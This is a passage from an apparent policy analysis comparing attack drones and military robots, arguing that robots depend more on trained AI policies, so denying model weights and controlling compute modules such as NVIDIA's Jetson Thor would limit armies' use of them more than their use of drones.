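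An attack drone usually destroys itself, so an army needs a constant supply, and officials get many chances to notice the orders. A robot dog that carries supplies or patrols a trench might last for months. Diverting a few dozen robot dogs would therefore matter more than diverting the same number of drones, and officials might have only one shipment to catch.

Drones and robots differ most in how much they depend on a trained policy. A person can fly a drone with no AI on board. According to the Institute for the Study of War, both sides began developing drones that could lock on to a target mainly to cope with jamming, and at first people still chose the targets. Even the V2U's recognition model only has to find a target, because ordinary flight software can steer the drone to it.

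A two-armed robot must find an object, then grasp it, adjust its grip and recover if the object slips. Without a good policy, it needs a person to control it remotely. Denying an army the weights would therefore limit its use of such robots more than its use of drones. Open models already make denial less effective for tasks the army can demonstrate itself.

The drone war suggests that the computer will be the hardest part of a robot to control. A Jetson Thor module cost about $3,000 at its launch in 2025, several times the price of an Orin, but it fits in a coat pocket, and NVIDIA sells it through the same kind of distributors as the Orin.
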